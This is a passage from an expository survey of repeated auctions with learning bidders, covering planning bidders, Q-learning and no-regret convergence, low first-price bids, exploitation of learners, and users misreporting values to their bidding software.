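The planner simulates the future with copies of the environment itself, so its simulated people tire exactly as the test people do and its simulated rivals bid from the true distribution. A real advertiser would have to estimate both from its own campaigns, and would again face the difficulties of learning from logs. Patard and colleagues did test errors in the estimate of immediate value, and the planner's score fell to about 3.80, close to that of the scaled-down bid, when the estimate ignored fatigue. But they did not test a planner whose simulated futures were wrong, so the 4.33 is better read as what planning could achieve with a perfect model. The planner also needs about 2.3 seconds per bid on a laptop processor, far too long for an auction that runs while a page loads, whereas PPO needs less than a thousandth of a second.

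Planning matters less in two simpler scenarios, whose optimal policies the researchers could compute exactly. In one, each win lowers the chance of later sales by about 10%. The best bid stays between 39% and 66% of the immediate value over the first 15 wins, and always bidding 50% scored 4.35, against 4.32 for the computed optimum, a difference due to noise. In the other, the value of an ad depends only on the time since the last win, and always bidding 60% scored 7.78, against 7.88 for the optimum. An advertiser in such a market needs to learn only the fraction of immediate value to bid, which is a single number, as in pacing.

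A fixed factor does worse when the cost of winning changes during the campaign. Patard and colleagues tested a version in which auctions came ten times as often at the start and fatigue wore off with time. The planner bid cautiously early and more freely later, and scored 6.53, compared with 6.09 for the best fixed factor.

A learned bidder's performance also depends on how the state is encoded in its inputs. In the scenario where only the time since the last win matters, PPO received the current time and the time of the last win as two inputs. It barely used the difference between them and did no better than a constant bid. Adding the time since the last win as an input raised its score from 7.05 to 7.64.

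### When the bidder's own plan is enough

In these experiments, each rival bid is a fresh draw that past auctions do not affect, and in this case the two sides of the dispute agree. If the rivals are one-time bidders who bid their values, a bidder's win deprives them of the highest rival value today and nothing later, so the dynamic pivot payment is the ordinary second price. A bidder who plans for its own surplus in second-price auctions therefore also makes the plan that is best for everybody.

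The firms renting the machine are different because each affects the price the other will face tomorrow. Competition weakens this effect. Suppose a third firm will want the machine tomorrow, at a value of 9. B then gains little by letting A finish its job today, because tomorrow's price will be high either way. By winning today, B gives up only 0.5 of tomorrow's surplus, compared with 5 without the third firm, so it bids 7.5. A bids 9.5 and wins, and this time that is the best outcome, with welfare of 20.5 compared with 19 if B had won.

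Bergemann and Välimäki found that when bidders plan ahead, an auction can be efficient or inefficient depending on the problem. In their scheduling problem, where each firm has one task for a shared facility, holding an ascending auction in every period produces the best schedule. A slight change to the example makes the same auction inefficient.

### When the owner changes the goal

The seller has to plan for the chance that an advertiser or a vehicle owner will want something else next week. Two papers on vehicle networks leave this problem to the bidder instead. Cars in these networks can send heavy computing tasks, such as planning a route through traffic, to nearby servers, and they bid for the servers' time in repeated second-price auctions. Tan, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Network Resource Allocation through Auction*, prove that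 a static version has equilibria with the best possible allocation. But the bidders would need complete information to find them, which they can't have when cars come and go. The paper's bidders instead learn from their own results, and choose both a price and whether to bid now or wait. In simulations, this lowered the share of failed tasks, the communication overhead and the variation in server load by up to 30%.

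Tan, Khalili and Karl (2024), in *Multi-Objective Optimization Using Adaptive Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, add owners who change their minds. The value of a server slot to a car stays fixed, but the car weighs six goals:

- its payoff from the auction;
- the cost of losing a bid;
- the time it spends waiting;
- its long-run rate of failed tasks;
- how fully the servers are used;
- fairness among the cars.

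The weights are private, and the experimenters redraw them at random intervals. Training a separate model for each set of weights would be slow, so the researchers first train one general model on many random sets. Each car then adapts its own copy. Whenever the copy's predictions of long-run rewards become less accurate than their recent average, the car retrains it briefly on new data. In simulations the cars did better than the benchmark algorithm on every individual and system measure, and a small on-board computer could produce a bid in six milliseconds.

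A car that weighs fairness or a low failure rate against its payoff violates the dynamic pivot mechanism's assumption that bidders maximize only their surplus. A seller could treat the weights as part of the reported state, but it would need to know the probability of each change, and owners would have to reveal preferences that this design deliberately keeps private. Tan and colleagues compared their bidders with other learning bidders, not with a planning auction. Their results show that a bidder can easily follow changing goals, but not that a seller that planned for them would do worse.

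### When bidders replace one another

The dynamic pivot mechanism can handle turnover by treating bidders who have not yet arrived, or who have left, as being in a state where they value nothing. The seller's model then has to include the probabilities of arrival and departure.

Bidders who only avoid regret in hindsight need no model of how preferences change. In first-price auctions, they are guaranteed to achieve at least half the maximum welfare, and part of this guarantee still holds when bidders are replaced, because the proof does not depend on who the rivals are. But each bidder's regret must be low during the rounds in question, which low regret over its whole history does not ensure.

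Suppose A's value is 1, ties go to A, and for 1,000 rounds its rival bids 0.1. A also bids 0.1 and earns 900. Bidding 0.3 would have earned 700. A new rival that values the item at 0.3 then replaces the old one and always bids 0.3. If A chooses the bid with the highest total payoff over all past rounds, it keeps bidding 0.1 until the total for 0.3 catches up, which takes 286 rounds. Over all 1,286 rounds A has almost no hindsight regret. But during the last 286 the item goes to a bidder who values it at 0.3, so welfare in those rounds is below half the maximum.

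In *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016) proved that welfare stays high even when bidders come and go often, if bidders have low regret over every stretch of rounds. When several items are on sale, one arrival could change who should get each of them, and the bidders who stay would have to relearn their bids. The proof therefore relies on a near-optimal allocation that changes little as bidders change.

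These results hold only for bidders whose values stay the same while they take part, so they do not cover a bidder that wins so often that its audience tires of it.

### What each side needs to know

For the auction to plan, the seller must know or learn how every bidder's value responds to every allocation, and then compute the best plan. A bidder that plans needs much less information, only how its own value responds to its wins and what prices it will face, and it is often the only one who can observe this. But the seller can account for how each win affects the other bidders later, which a bidder has no reason to do.

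Whether the bidders or the auction should plan therefore depends on how strongly bidders affect each other's future preferences. When thousands of advertisers compete for each impression, one advertiser's win hardly changes what its rivals will want tomorrow, so letting bidders plan works nearly as well as having the auction plan. The case for having the auction plan is stronger when a few firms compete repeatedly for machines, spectrum or computing capacity.

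The experiments so far do not measure this difference. Patard and colleagues simulate a single buyer who plans, and Leon and Etesami compare their learned auction with the ideal version of the same auction. A direct test would simulate several bidders who stay in the market and whose values depend on their past wins. One version would use second-price auctions and bidders who plan, and the other would use a dynamic pivot mechanism. In both, the planner would have to use the same limited data to estimate how values change. Researchers could then compare welfare as the number of bidders grows, and measure how much a bidder gains by lying to a seller whose model is slightly wrong.

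## Whether learning bidders reach the prices that theory predicts

The planner in Patard and colleagues' experiments faced rivals whose bids never responded to its own. In most automated markets the rivals are learning too, so each bidder's adjustments change what the others should do. Theory predicts that if two bidders know that their values are 1 and 0.5, the one with the higher value wins and pays about 0.5 in equilibrium, under both the first-price and the second-price rule. Researchers disagree about whether learning bidders reach this price.

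General results on learning in games do not show whether learning bidders reach the predicted prices. According to the survey by Bichler and colleagues, learning can converge to an equilibrium, cycle or become chaotic. Low hindsight regret guarantees only that the outcome is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and in a first-price auction some of these equilibria have prices as low as 26% of the competitive level.

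The seller may lose little revenue when bids fail to converge. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated two bidders competing for two advertising slots, the lower of which brings half as many clicks as the upper. Each bidder values a click at 1 and pays its own bid per click. The bids never settled, yet the seller collected 31% of the total value, close to the 33% it would collect in equilibrium. The shortfall depends on the auction format, the bidders' values and the learning algorithm.

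### First-price auctions with fixed values

The best positive results concern mean-based learners, which almost always play the bid with the best total payoff so far. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each bidder's value stays the same in every round. Its example is a few large travel sites competing for the same "hotel booking" slot.

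Suppose three bidders each value an item at 10 and can bid whole numbers from 0 to 9, with ties broken at random. If all three bid 0, each earns 3.33 on average, but a bidder who switched to 1 would win for certain and earn 9. A bid of 0 is never better than a bid of 1, so the bidders learn to avoid it. Once nobody bids 0, a bid of 1 is never better than a bid of 2, and the same reasoning eliminates each bid up to 8. In a three-way tie at 8, each bidder earns 0.67 on average, but one who switched to 9 would earn 1, so all three end up bidding 9.

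With two bidders, the last step of this argument fails. A tie at 8 earns each of them 1 on average, and raising the bid to 9 also earns 1, so both 8 and 9 are equilibrium bids. Deng and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how many bidders share the highest value:

- **Three or more.** The bidders' strategies converge to an equilibrium.
- **Two.** In the long run the bidders play an equilibrium in almost every round, but their strategies may never settle.
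- **One.** The bidders may not converge at all.

The proof that bids can fail to settle when there is a single highest bidder uses an algorithm that always picks the bid with the best record and does not guarantee low hindsight regret. In experiments, bids also sometimes failed to settle under exponential weights. Kolumbus and Nisan show that if the long-run frequencies of two mean-based no-regret learners' bids settle, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the second-highest value. In their simulations with values of 1 and 0.5, the bids settled at this outcome.

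Mean-based learning excludes many of the low-price patterns that low hindsight regret allows. Suppose two bidders with value 1 always submit equal bids, and they bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 in a quarter of the rounds each. Neither has hindsight regret, although the average price is only 0.46. But a bid of 0.01 would have done as well as 0 in three quarters of the rounds and much better in the rest, so a mean-based learner would stop bidding 0 and the pattern would end. Bidders could sustain it only with algorithms written to follow it.

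These are long-run results, and Deng and colleagues do not know how fast the bids converge. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, convergence was perhaps slowest with two equal values.

### Why a truthful auction can end up cheap

Learning bidders might be expected to do best in a second-price auction, where honesty is optimal whatever the rivals do. Kolumbus and Nisan show that the price can nevertheless stay far below the second-highest value. In their main example, two bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 use exponential weights (also known as multiplicative weights) and never bid above their values. The stronger bidder wins almost every auction and pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5. The explanation has three steps:

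1. At first, both bidders spread their bids evenly over the bids open to them. The weaker bidder sometimes bids 0.5, since no lower bid ever earns it more.
2. In those rounds, the stronger bidder loses if it has bid less than 0.5, although a higher bid would have earned it 0.5. Its weights on low bids shrink quickly, and soon it always bids above 0.5.
3. From then on, the weaker bidder loses whatever it bids. All its possible bids earn zero, so their relative weights stop changing.

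The weaker bidder's bids end up spread between 0 and 0.5. Their average is slightly above the 0.25 that an even spread would give, because the weaker bidder won a few early auctions, mostly with higher bids, and its weights still reflect those wins.

Neither bidder has a reason to change its bid, because the stronger one pays the same price for any bid above 0.5 and the weaker one can't win at a profit. Welfare is at its maximum, but the seller loses almost half of the expected revenue. The low price also gives users a reason to misstate their values to their own software.

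*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens generally in truthful auctions whose rules involve no randomness. It also shows that the runner-up in a second-price auction does learn to bid its true value if its learning rate is much higher than the winner's, by a factor that grows with the number of rounds. The runner-up then reaches its true value while the winner is still making low bids. If the two learning rates are similar, the runner-up's average bid stays below its value.

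Aggarwal and colleagues prove that when two bidders' values are drawn from the same uniform distribution and then fixed, a second-price auction with any useful reserve price still earns less from mean-based learners than from bidders who bid their true values from the start. The gap does not shrink as the number of rounds grows.

### Adding a little randomness

The weaker bidder stops learning because its bid no longer affects its payoff. The seller can change this by using an auction in which bidding one's true value is strictly better than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based no-regret learners converge to bidding their true values in every such auction. The seller can get the same convergence by mixing a small share of such an auction into an ordinary truthful one.

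A seller could run a second-price auction in 99% of rounds. In the other 1%, it would pick one of the two bidders at random, draw a price between 0 and 1, and sell to that bidder at that price if its bid is at least as high. The weaker bidder, with value 0.5, would then earn more by bidding its value, because a bid of 0.25 loses the sale whenever the random price is between 0.25 and 0.5. Over a million rounds, it would earn about 469 on average by always bidding 0.25 and 625 by always bidding 0.5. Once both bidders bid their values, the seller earns 0.498 per round, compared with 0.27 in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation.

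The random rounds reduce revenue because the item sometimes goes to the weaker bidder or to nobody. With more randomness, bidders learn faster, but the seller loses more revenue once they have learned. Aggarwal and colleagues measure the total loss against a second-price auction with honest bids. If the seller must use the same rules throughout, the loss over T rounds grows at least like T to the power 3/4. If the seller can switch once, from a randomized auction to a plain second-price auction, the loss grows only like the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give losses of about 3% and 0.1% of a unit per round after a million rounds. The seller must fix the time of the switch in advance so that bidders cannot influence it.

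The proofs assume that each learner finds out what every possible bid would have earned and never bids above its value. They also concern values that stay the same. If the bidders' values change from round to round, the market supplies its own randomness, because a bidder who usually loses sometimes has the higher value. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Feng and others that mean-based learners whose values are redrawn in every round reach the textbook equilibrium in both formats. (For the first-price auction, Feng and others proved this for two bidders with uniform values.)

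### Q-learning bidders and low first-price bids

Simulations with a different algorithm, Q-learning, point the other way, with first-price auctions in trouble and second-price auctions competitive. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders who both value the item at 1 and choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. For each bid, a bidder stores one number, its estimate of the total discounted payoff from using that bid now and the best bids afterwards. In each auction, it does the following:

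1. It uses the bid with the highest number, or occasionally a random bid. The chance of a random bid starts at 2.5% and falls toward zero.
2. It observes its own payoff and moves the number for the bid it used 5% of the way toward that payoff plus 0.99 times the highest number.
3. It leaves the other 18 numbers unchanged.

The bidder's payoff estimates all start higher than any payoff it could achieve, so it tries every bid early on. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran the experiment 1,000 times for each format, with a million auctions in each run. Average revenue at the end was 0.95, the highest possible bid, in second-price auctions, but only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

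Bids end up low because bidders return to earlier bids. Suppose both bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time, earns 0.65 and switches. The other now earns nothing at 0.30, so it tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each then earns only 0.325 on average. Their estimates of what 0.30 earns still date from when both bid it, so both eventually go back to it.

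In a first-price auction, a bidder that has just outbid its rival can save money by lowering its bid to just above the rival's, which makes the two bidders more likely to return to low bids. A second-price auction doesn't give bidders this incentive, because the winner already pays the rival's bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others.

- **Honesty is easier to learn.** They varied the price between the winner's bid and the losing bid. Auctions close to the second-price rule stayed competitive, even though bidding the maximum was no longer the best choice against every rival bid.
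- **Profitable changes are harder to find in a first-price auction.** They let bidders experiment only with the next bid up or down, which makes a profitable change equally easy to find in both formats. The results hardly changed.
- **Second-price bidders never discover low bids.** They started both bidders at 0.4 with more experimentation. The second-price bidders returned to competitive bids, and the first-price bidders stayed low.

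When they instead made the algorithm sometimes choose the lowest bid that looked almost as good as the best one, bids fell below the equilibrium in second-price auctions as well. This supports their explanation, because the change added the downward pressure on bids that second-price auctions otherwise lack.

### Punishment or outdated estimates

In economists' explanation of low bids in repeated auctions, a bidder avoids outbidding its rival because the rival would retaliate with high bids later. Calvano and others showed in 2020 that pricing algorithms can learn similar behavior. Their Q-learning sellers, which remembered past prices, punished a rival's price cut and then gradually returned to high prices.

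Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders cannot do this on purpose, because their only record of earlier auctions is their 19 numbers. A simpler possibility is that they stop experimenting before they find a better bid. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz kept the chance of a random bid at 0.1% for 100 million auctions. First-price bids still stayed low, although they moved among several levels instead of settling on one.

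The bidders did find better bids and use them, but their payoff estimates for other bids are out of date. At a 0.1% rate of experimentation, a bidder tries any one of the 19 bids at random only about once in 19,000 auctions, and each trial moves the estimate only 5% of the way toward the new result. An estimate can therefore stay wrong for a very long time after the rival has changed its bid.

The remedy for prices that depart from the theory's prediction depends on the cause. Showing bidders more about their rivals' bids should correct their estimates if those are out of date, but it could make punishment easier if the bidders are punishing one another.

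### Showing losers the price to win

Banchio and Skrzypacz repeated the first-price experiment with bidders who learn the highest rival bid after each auction and use it to update their estimates for all 19 possible bids. Bids rose to about 0.9, close to the competitive level. Once the rival bids 0.35, the bidder can calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing. Its estimate for 0.30 falls at once, so it no longer has a reason to return to that bid.

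When Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, it started telling buyers the minimum bid that would have won. The simulation suggests that this disclosure protects revenue, but only if the bidding software uses the information in this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders could instead switch to algorithms that remember recent bids, and that these algorithms might learn to take turns winning.

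### How fragile the low bids are

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids and then changed the algorithm's settings. Bids rose close to the equilibrium when the stored numbers started at zero instead of 100 and the rate of experimentation was constant. They also rose close to it when the discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.99. Revenue also rose when the two bidders used different settings.

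Changing the algorithms had a larger effect. When both bidders used Exp3, a version of exponential weights for bidders who see only their own payoff, they quickly reached the equilibrium. When one used Exp3 and the other Q-learning, the Q-learner also reached it, but more slowly. Most other combinations of common algorithms reached it too. The exceptions paired certain Q-learners with either a simple algorithm that explores at random at a fixed rate or one that favors bids it has tried less often.

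Deng and colleagues' theorem predicts that mean-based learners will reach an equilibrium in this market, a first-price auction with two bidders of equal value. A mean-based learner evaluates every bid against the same history of rival bids. But a Q-learner that updates its estimate for only one bid at a time compares a recent result for its current bid with older results for other bids, from when the rival was bidding differently.

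Bichler and colleagues conclude that algorithms usually do not collude. Their evidence is strong for simple, stationary markets, but their bidders had no memory of past bids, whereas the pricing algorithms used memory to punish rivals.

### Competition, algorithm settings and budgets

Most simulations change one or two things at a time. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) varied many factors together in six experiments, so the effect of each factor is an average over many combinations of the others. The experiment with Q-learning and constant values, for example, varied ten factors in 1,024 runs. Two other experiments used contextual bandits, algorithms that predict the payoff of each bid from what the bidder knows before the auction. The last two used budget pacing, one with dual gradient steps and the other with a feedback controller.

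The table shows how revenue late in the simulation changed, as a percentage of average revenue in the same experiment.

| Bidders' algorithm | Four bidders instead of two | First-price instead of second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | +21% | +1% (not significant) |
| Q-learning, values redrawn each round | +24% | −12% |
| Contextual bandit (LinUCB) | +57% | −21% |
| Contextual bandit (Thompson sampling) | +21% | −9% |
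| Pacing by dual gradient steps | +54% | +9% |
| Pacing by feedback controller | +37% | +25% |

In the four experiments without budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than any setting of the algorithm. For Q-learning with constant values, the most important setting was the discount factor, and revenue was 11% lower with a factor of 0.95 than with bidders who cared only about the current auction. The learning rate and the starting estimates hardly mattered. This seems to contradict Bichler and colleagues, who found the starting estimates crucial. A likely reason for the difference is that Rawat's bidders began by bidding entirely at random and did so less and less over 90% of the run, which gave them time to correct a bad start.

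Rawat's results also cast doubt on whether revealing the winning bid raises revenue with every Q-learner. His Q-learners with constant values brought in slightly less revenue when they updated all their estimates after each auction than when they updated only one, and this held in first-price auctions too. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite with their settings.

Raising every bidder's budget from a quarter of what its average value would cost to the full amount increased revenue by 94% with dual gradient steps and by 72% with the controller. Both effects were larger than the effect of doubling the number of bidders. In the experiment with dual gradient steps, the bidders' goal also affected revenue more than their number did, because software that maximizes the value it wins bids higher than software that maximizes surplus.

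The bidding rules help explain the reversal between formats. Rawat's pacing software lowers its bids only to control spending, even in a first-price auction. A bidder with a loose budget therefore bids close to its value, and if it wins, the seller collects the whole bid instead of the runner-up's. Bidders with tight budgets spend most of what they have in either format. In the experiment with the feedback controller, the advantage of first-price auctions was almost entirely confined to loose budgets. That advantage could shrink or disappear if the software also learned to lower its bids to pay less when it wins.

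Tight budgets and bad learning can both produce low bids, and Rawat measures only the outcome and does not try to identify the cause. He warns that a regulator could mistake low bids from budget-limited software for collusion and recommend a change of auction format that lowers revenue further.

### Revenue after the move to first-price auctions

Field data should help decide between these accounts, but they are hard to interpret. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Alcobendas and Zeithammer that found lower bids after the move to first-price auctions. They also cite reports of large revenue losses from some ad exchanges. Bidders also took time to adjust. But the exchanges switched at different times, which may have moved demand between them, and advertising budgets changed with the season and the economy. Nobody outside the bidding firms knows the advertisers' values, so researchers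 cannot tell from the data whether a low bid is below the equilibrium.

Lower revenue could also be an equilibrium outcome. Bichler and colleagues studied bidders who maximize return on investment, meaning the surplus from each win divided by its price. Such bidders still do best by bidding their value in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, they bid much less than surplus-maximizing bidders, because the higher return at a low price makes up for winning less often. With two bidders, uniform values between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of 0.05, a bidder with value 1 bids about 0.25 in equilibrium, compared with about 0.50 for a surplus-maximizing bidder.

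If one of two bidders maximizes return on investment and the other maximizes surplus, moving from a second-price to a first-price auction lowers revenue by up to 30%. The loss shrinks as more bidders enter. In simulations with three bidders using Exp3, revenue matched these equilibrium predictions. A drop in revenue after a change of format is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms have learned to collude.

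Retail markets provide better field evidence that software raises prices. Rawat cites a study of German petrol stations whose margins rose by 9% to 28% after they adopted pricing algorithms. Petrol stations post prices rather than bid, so the result is weak evidence about which auction format is safer.

### What depends on the algorithm

The low first-price revenue in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment depends on the algorithm. In the same market with the same two values, Exp3 bidders reach the equilibrium, and so do Q-learners whose estimates start at zero.

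The cause of the low second-price revenue in Kolumbus and Nisan's experiment is harder to identify. Their bidders have values of 1 and 0.5, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's both have a value of 1. When values are equal, a bidder that keeps losing can always earn something by bidding more, so it never stops learning, but a bidder with a lower value than its rival reaches a point where no bid helps. Banchio and Skrzypacz's competitive second-price result for Q-learning may therefore come from the equal values rather than the algorithm. They list unequal values as an open question, which could be tested just by repeating their experiment with values of 1 and 0.5.

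Of the effects that auction theory predicts, the rise in revenue from adding bidders depends least on the bidders' learning algorithm. Revenue rose with the number of bidders in all six of Rawat's experiments. A seller who does not know what software the bidders use has more reason to attract another bidder than to change the auction format.

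## Whether learning bidders can be exploited

The learning bidders in the last section faced other learners, but a seller or rival who knows how a bidder learns can plan against that bidder. Low hindsight regret protects the bidder less than it seems to, because regret is calculated with the prices held fixed, and the seller or rival can choose those prices.

A planner can always gain by committing to one strategy and waiting until the learner finds its best response. Economists call the most a player can earn this way its Stackelberg value. For a seller with one buyer, this is the revenue from Myerson's reserve price. The question is whether a planner can earn more than that from a learner.

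### A seller who gives items away first

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) showed in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller can earn much more than the best fixed price would bring in. In their example, the buyer's value in each round is 0.25 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. The buyer uses a mean-based learner, which keeps a separate record for each value and almost always plays the bid with the best total payoff so far.

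The seller accepts only bids of 0 or 1. A bidder who bids 0 gets nothing and pays nothing. A bidder who bids 1 gets the item, for which the seller charges 0 in the first 600 rounds and 1 in the last 600.

| Buyer's value | Surplus per item, rounds 1 to 600 | Surplus per item, rounds 601 to 1,200 | Stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | after round 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | never |
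| 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time. The total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price earns.

The buyer keeps overpaying because a bid of 1 has still been profitable over all the rounds so far. Braverman and colleagues point out that a learner can't know whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. The buyer also has no hindsight regret. With a value of 0.5 it earns nothing overall, but no fixed bid would have earned more. It would have earned 50 by bidding as it does at a value of 0.25 and stopping after round 800, but hindsight regret compares its earnings only with those of fixed bids.

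The seller can collect almost the buyer's entire value, 600 in this example, by offering more bids and staggering the free and expensive periods. The same auction works for any distribution of values, and the seller can fix all the prices in advance.

This scheme relies on a buyer that will bid above its value, which makes no sense in a first-price auction. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still gain by lowering the reserve price over time. Suppose only a bid of 0.5 wins in the first 400 rounds, and a bid of 0.25 also wins after that. With a value of 1, the buyer earns 0.5 per item from the higher bid and 0.75 from the lower one. But the lower bid starts winning 400 rounds later, and its total does not catch up until round 1,200, so the buyer pays 0.5 throughout. The seller earns 350.

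### A rival who plans ahead

Hartline illustrates the same weakness with a small game between a planner and a mean-based learner. Each cell gives the planner's payoff first and the learner's second.

| Planner's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner plays Up for 500 rounds, and the learner responds with Left, whose total payoff reaches 50. The planner then switches to Down. After 50 more rounds, Left's total is back to zero and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but Middle's total is −450 and needs the remaining 450 rounds to recover. The planner earns 2 in each of those rounds, or 900 altogether. With a fixed strategy the planner would earn nothing, because the learner would choose Middle if the planner played Down more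 than half the time, and otherwise the planner would gain nothing from Right.

Budgets add another way to gain. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) studies two bidders in repeated second-price auctions. Each wants as much value as its budget can buy and has no other use for the money. The learner bids its value multiplied by a pacing factor, which a simple feedback controller raises after a cheap auction and lowers after an expensive one.

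Suppose both bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, and each has a budget of 1 per auction. If both use pacing, each settles on a factor of 6 and wins an average value of 0.33 per auction. A rival who plans can win 0.36 against a learner that keeps pacing. The rival bids more than pacing would suggest on items it hardly wants, and even bids enough to win a third of the time when the item is worth nothing to it. When the rival loses, the learner pays a higher price, so the learner's budget runs down faster and its factor drops to about 4.8. The rival then pays less for everything it wins, and the learner's average value falls to 0.29.

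A rival with a budget may also gain by changing its strategy partway through. In another of their examples, one action earns the rival 3 and costs 3, and a second earns 1 and costs nothing, if the learner plays the matching response. With an average budget of 0.5 per round, a rival that keeps to one strategy can do no better than the second action, earning 1 per round. If it uses the first action for a sixth of the rounds and the second for the rest, it earns an average of 4/3 on the same budget. This works even if the learner responds instantly.

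The natural limit on exploitation with budgets is therefore the rival's gain from the best plan with two such phases. Fikioris and colleagues prove that a rival who keeps changing its bids can exceed this limit by at most on the order of T^(2/3) over T auctions. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.01 per auction after a million auctions. The proof requires that whenever the learner's value is positive, it is not tiny compared with the rival's, which holds if values come in whole cents. Without that condition, the rival's extra gain can grow almost in proportion to the number of auctions. The result extends to first-price auctions if the learner uses only pacing.

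The guarantee limits the rival's gain to what it could earn by committing, but does not recover the learner's loss. In the uniform example, the rival's 0.36 is already the most it can earn by committing, so the controller does not prevent it.

This protection comes from the structure of auctions. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, show that in general games a planner can exploit any learner that does not randomize. For example, if the planner wins whenever the two players' choices differ, it can simulate the learner and win every round instead of half. They also give an efficient randomized algorithm that holds the planner to the two-phase limit in every game with budgets. The algorithm forecasts the payoffs and costs of its actions and plays the best response its budget allows.

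### A user who misleads their own software

In the second-price auctions described in the last section, the agent with the lower value stops learning and bids well below its value. Kolumbus and Nisan show that this gives users a reason to exaggerate their values. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4, and the rival's agent has a value of 0.5. The user's agent loses almost every auction if the user reports 0.4, but if the user reports 1, it wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, and the user earns about 0.13 per round.

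A higher report lowers the price further because it makes the user's agent less likely to bid below 0.5 early on, so the rival's agent wins fewer early auctions and learns less about the benefit of high bids. Exaggeration becomes unprofitable when the rival's report reaches about twice the user's true value, because the average price then exceeds what the item is worth to the user. In the example, the item also goes to the user who values it less.

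In first-price auctions, users do best to report their values honestly to their agents, at least when the agents are mean-based and their bids settle in the long run. The agent with the higher reported value then wins and pays about the second-highest report, so the users in effect face a second-price auction. The user with a value of 0.4 who reported 1 would win, pay about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 per round. Second-price auctions therefore reward honesty from users who bid directly but lying from users who bid through these agents, while the reverse holds for first-price auctions.

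The advantage of first-price auctions does not extend to a sale of two advertising slots. One user gains by exaggerating as much as possible and the other by understating somewhat. The seller then receives 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both report honestly.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, explain why a user might mislead software acting for them. A false report works as a commitment, since the other agents adapt to the behavior it produces. In their example, two firms each have a production cost of 0.5 per unit and let an agent choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output. If both report their costs honestly, each earns 0.028. If one reports a cost of 0.375 instead, its agent produces more, the other agent cuts back, and the first firm earns 0.031. When both firms report strategically, each claims a cost of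 0.4 and earns only 0.02.

### Advertisers who misstate their limits

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, ask whether an advertiser should report its target cost per sale honestly to its auto-bidder. The answer depends on how we treat markets with several equilibria. Alimohammadi and others (2023) used a strict test, which requires the worst outcome after an honest report to be at least as good as the best outcome after any false one. First-price and second-price auctions both fail this test, whether advertisers report targets or budgets.

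A small example shows how strict the test is. Two advertisers will each pay up to $1 per sale, and either can get one sale from a first ad. Only advertiser A can get a sale from a second ad, which costs it nothing. In a second-price auction, either advertiser can win the first ad in equilibrium by bidding far above $1. The winner pays $1, and the other can't gain by changing its bid. A therefore gets one sale or two, depending on the equilibrium. If A reports a target of $0.90, it can still get both ads, at an average cost of $0.50. A's best outcome from the false report (two sales) is better than its worst from the honest one (one sale), even though lowering the target didn't help A.

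Liaw and Zhu therefore use two tests. The first, for a cautious advertiser, compares the worst outcome of an honest report with the worst outcome of a false one, and the second compares the best outcomes. Second-price auctions pass both tests when advertisers report targets and auto-bidders can choose a separate bid for each ad. Liaw and Zhu prove the same for two advertisers when each auto-bidder must scale all its bids by one factor. They consider only reports below the true target, because a higher report could make the auto-bidder exceed the advertiser's real limit. An advertiser who is sure which equilibrium its report will bring about may still have a reason to lie, and these results do not settle whether advertisers have a reason to misreport budgets.

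### Agents that pay each other

Software agents might also pay one another outside the auction. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each user chooses a payment rule for their agent, and the no-regret agents then bid for many rounds.

Suppose two users value an item at 1 and 0.5 in a second-price auction. The first user's agent pays the other agent 0.01 whenever the other bids zero. The second agent cannot win at a profit against a bid of 1, so it learns to bid zero and collect the payment. In the long run, the first user wins at a price of zero and earns 0.99 after the payment, and the seller earns nothing. The first user also instructs their agent to make a very large payment if it ever bids anything but 1. The agent never makes this payment in the long run, but the threat of it stops the second user from paying the first agent to bid less.

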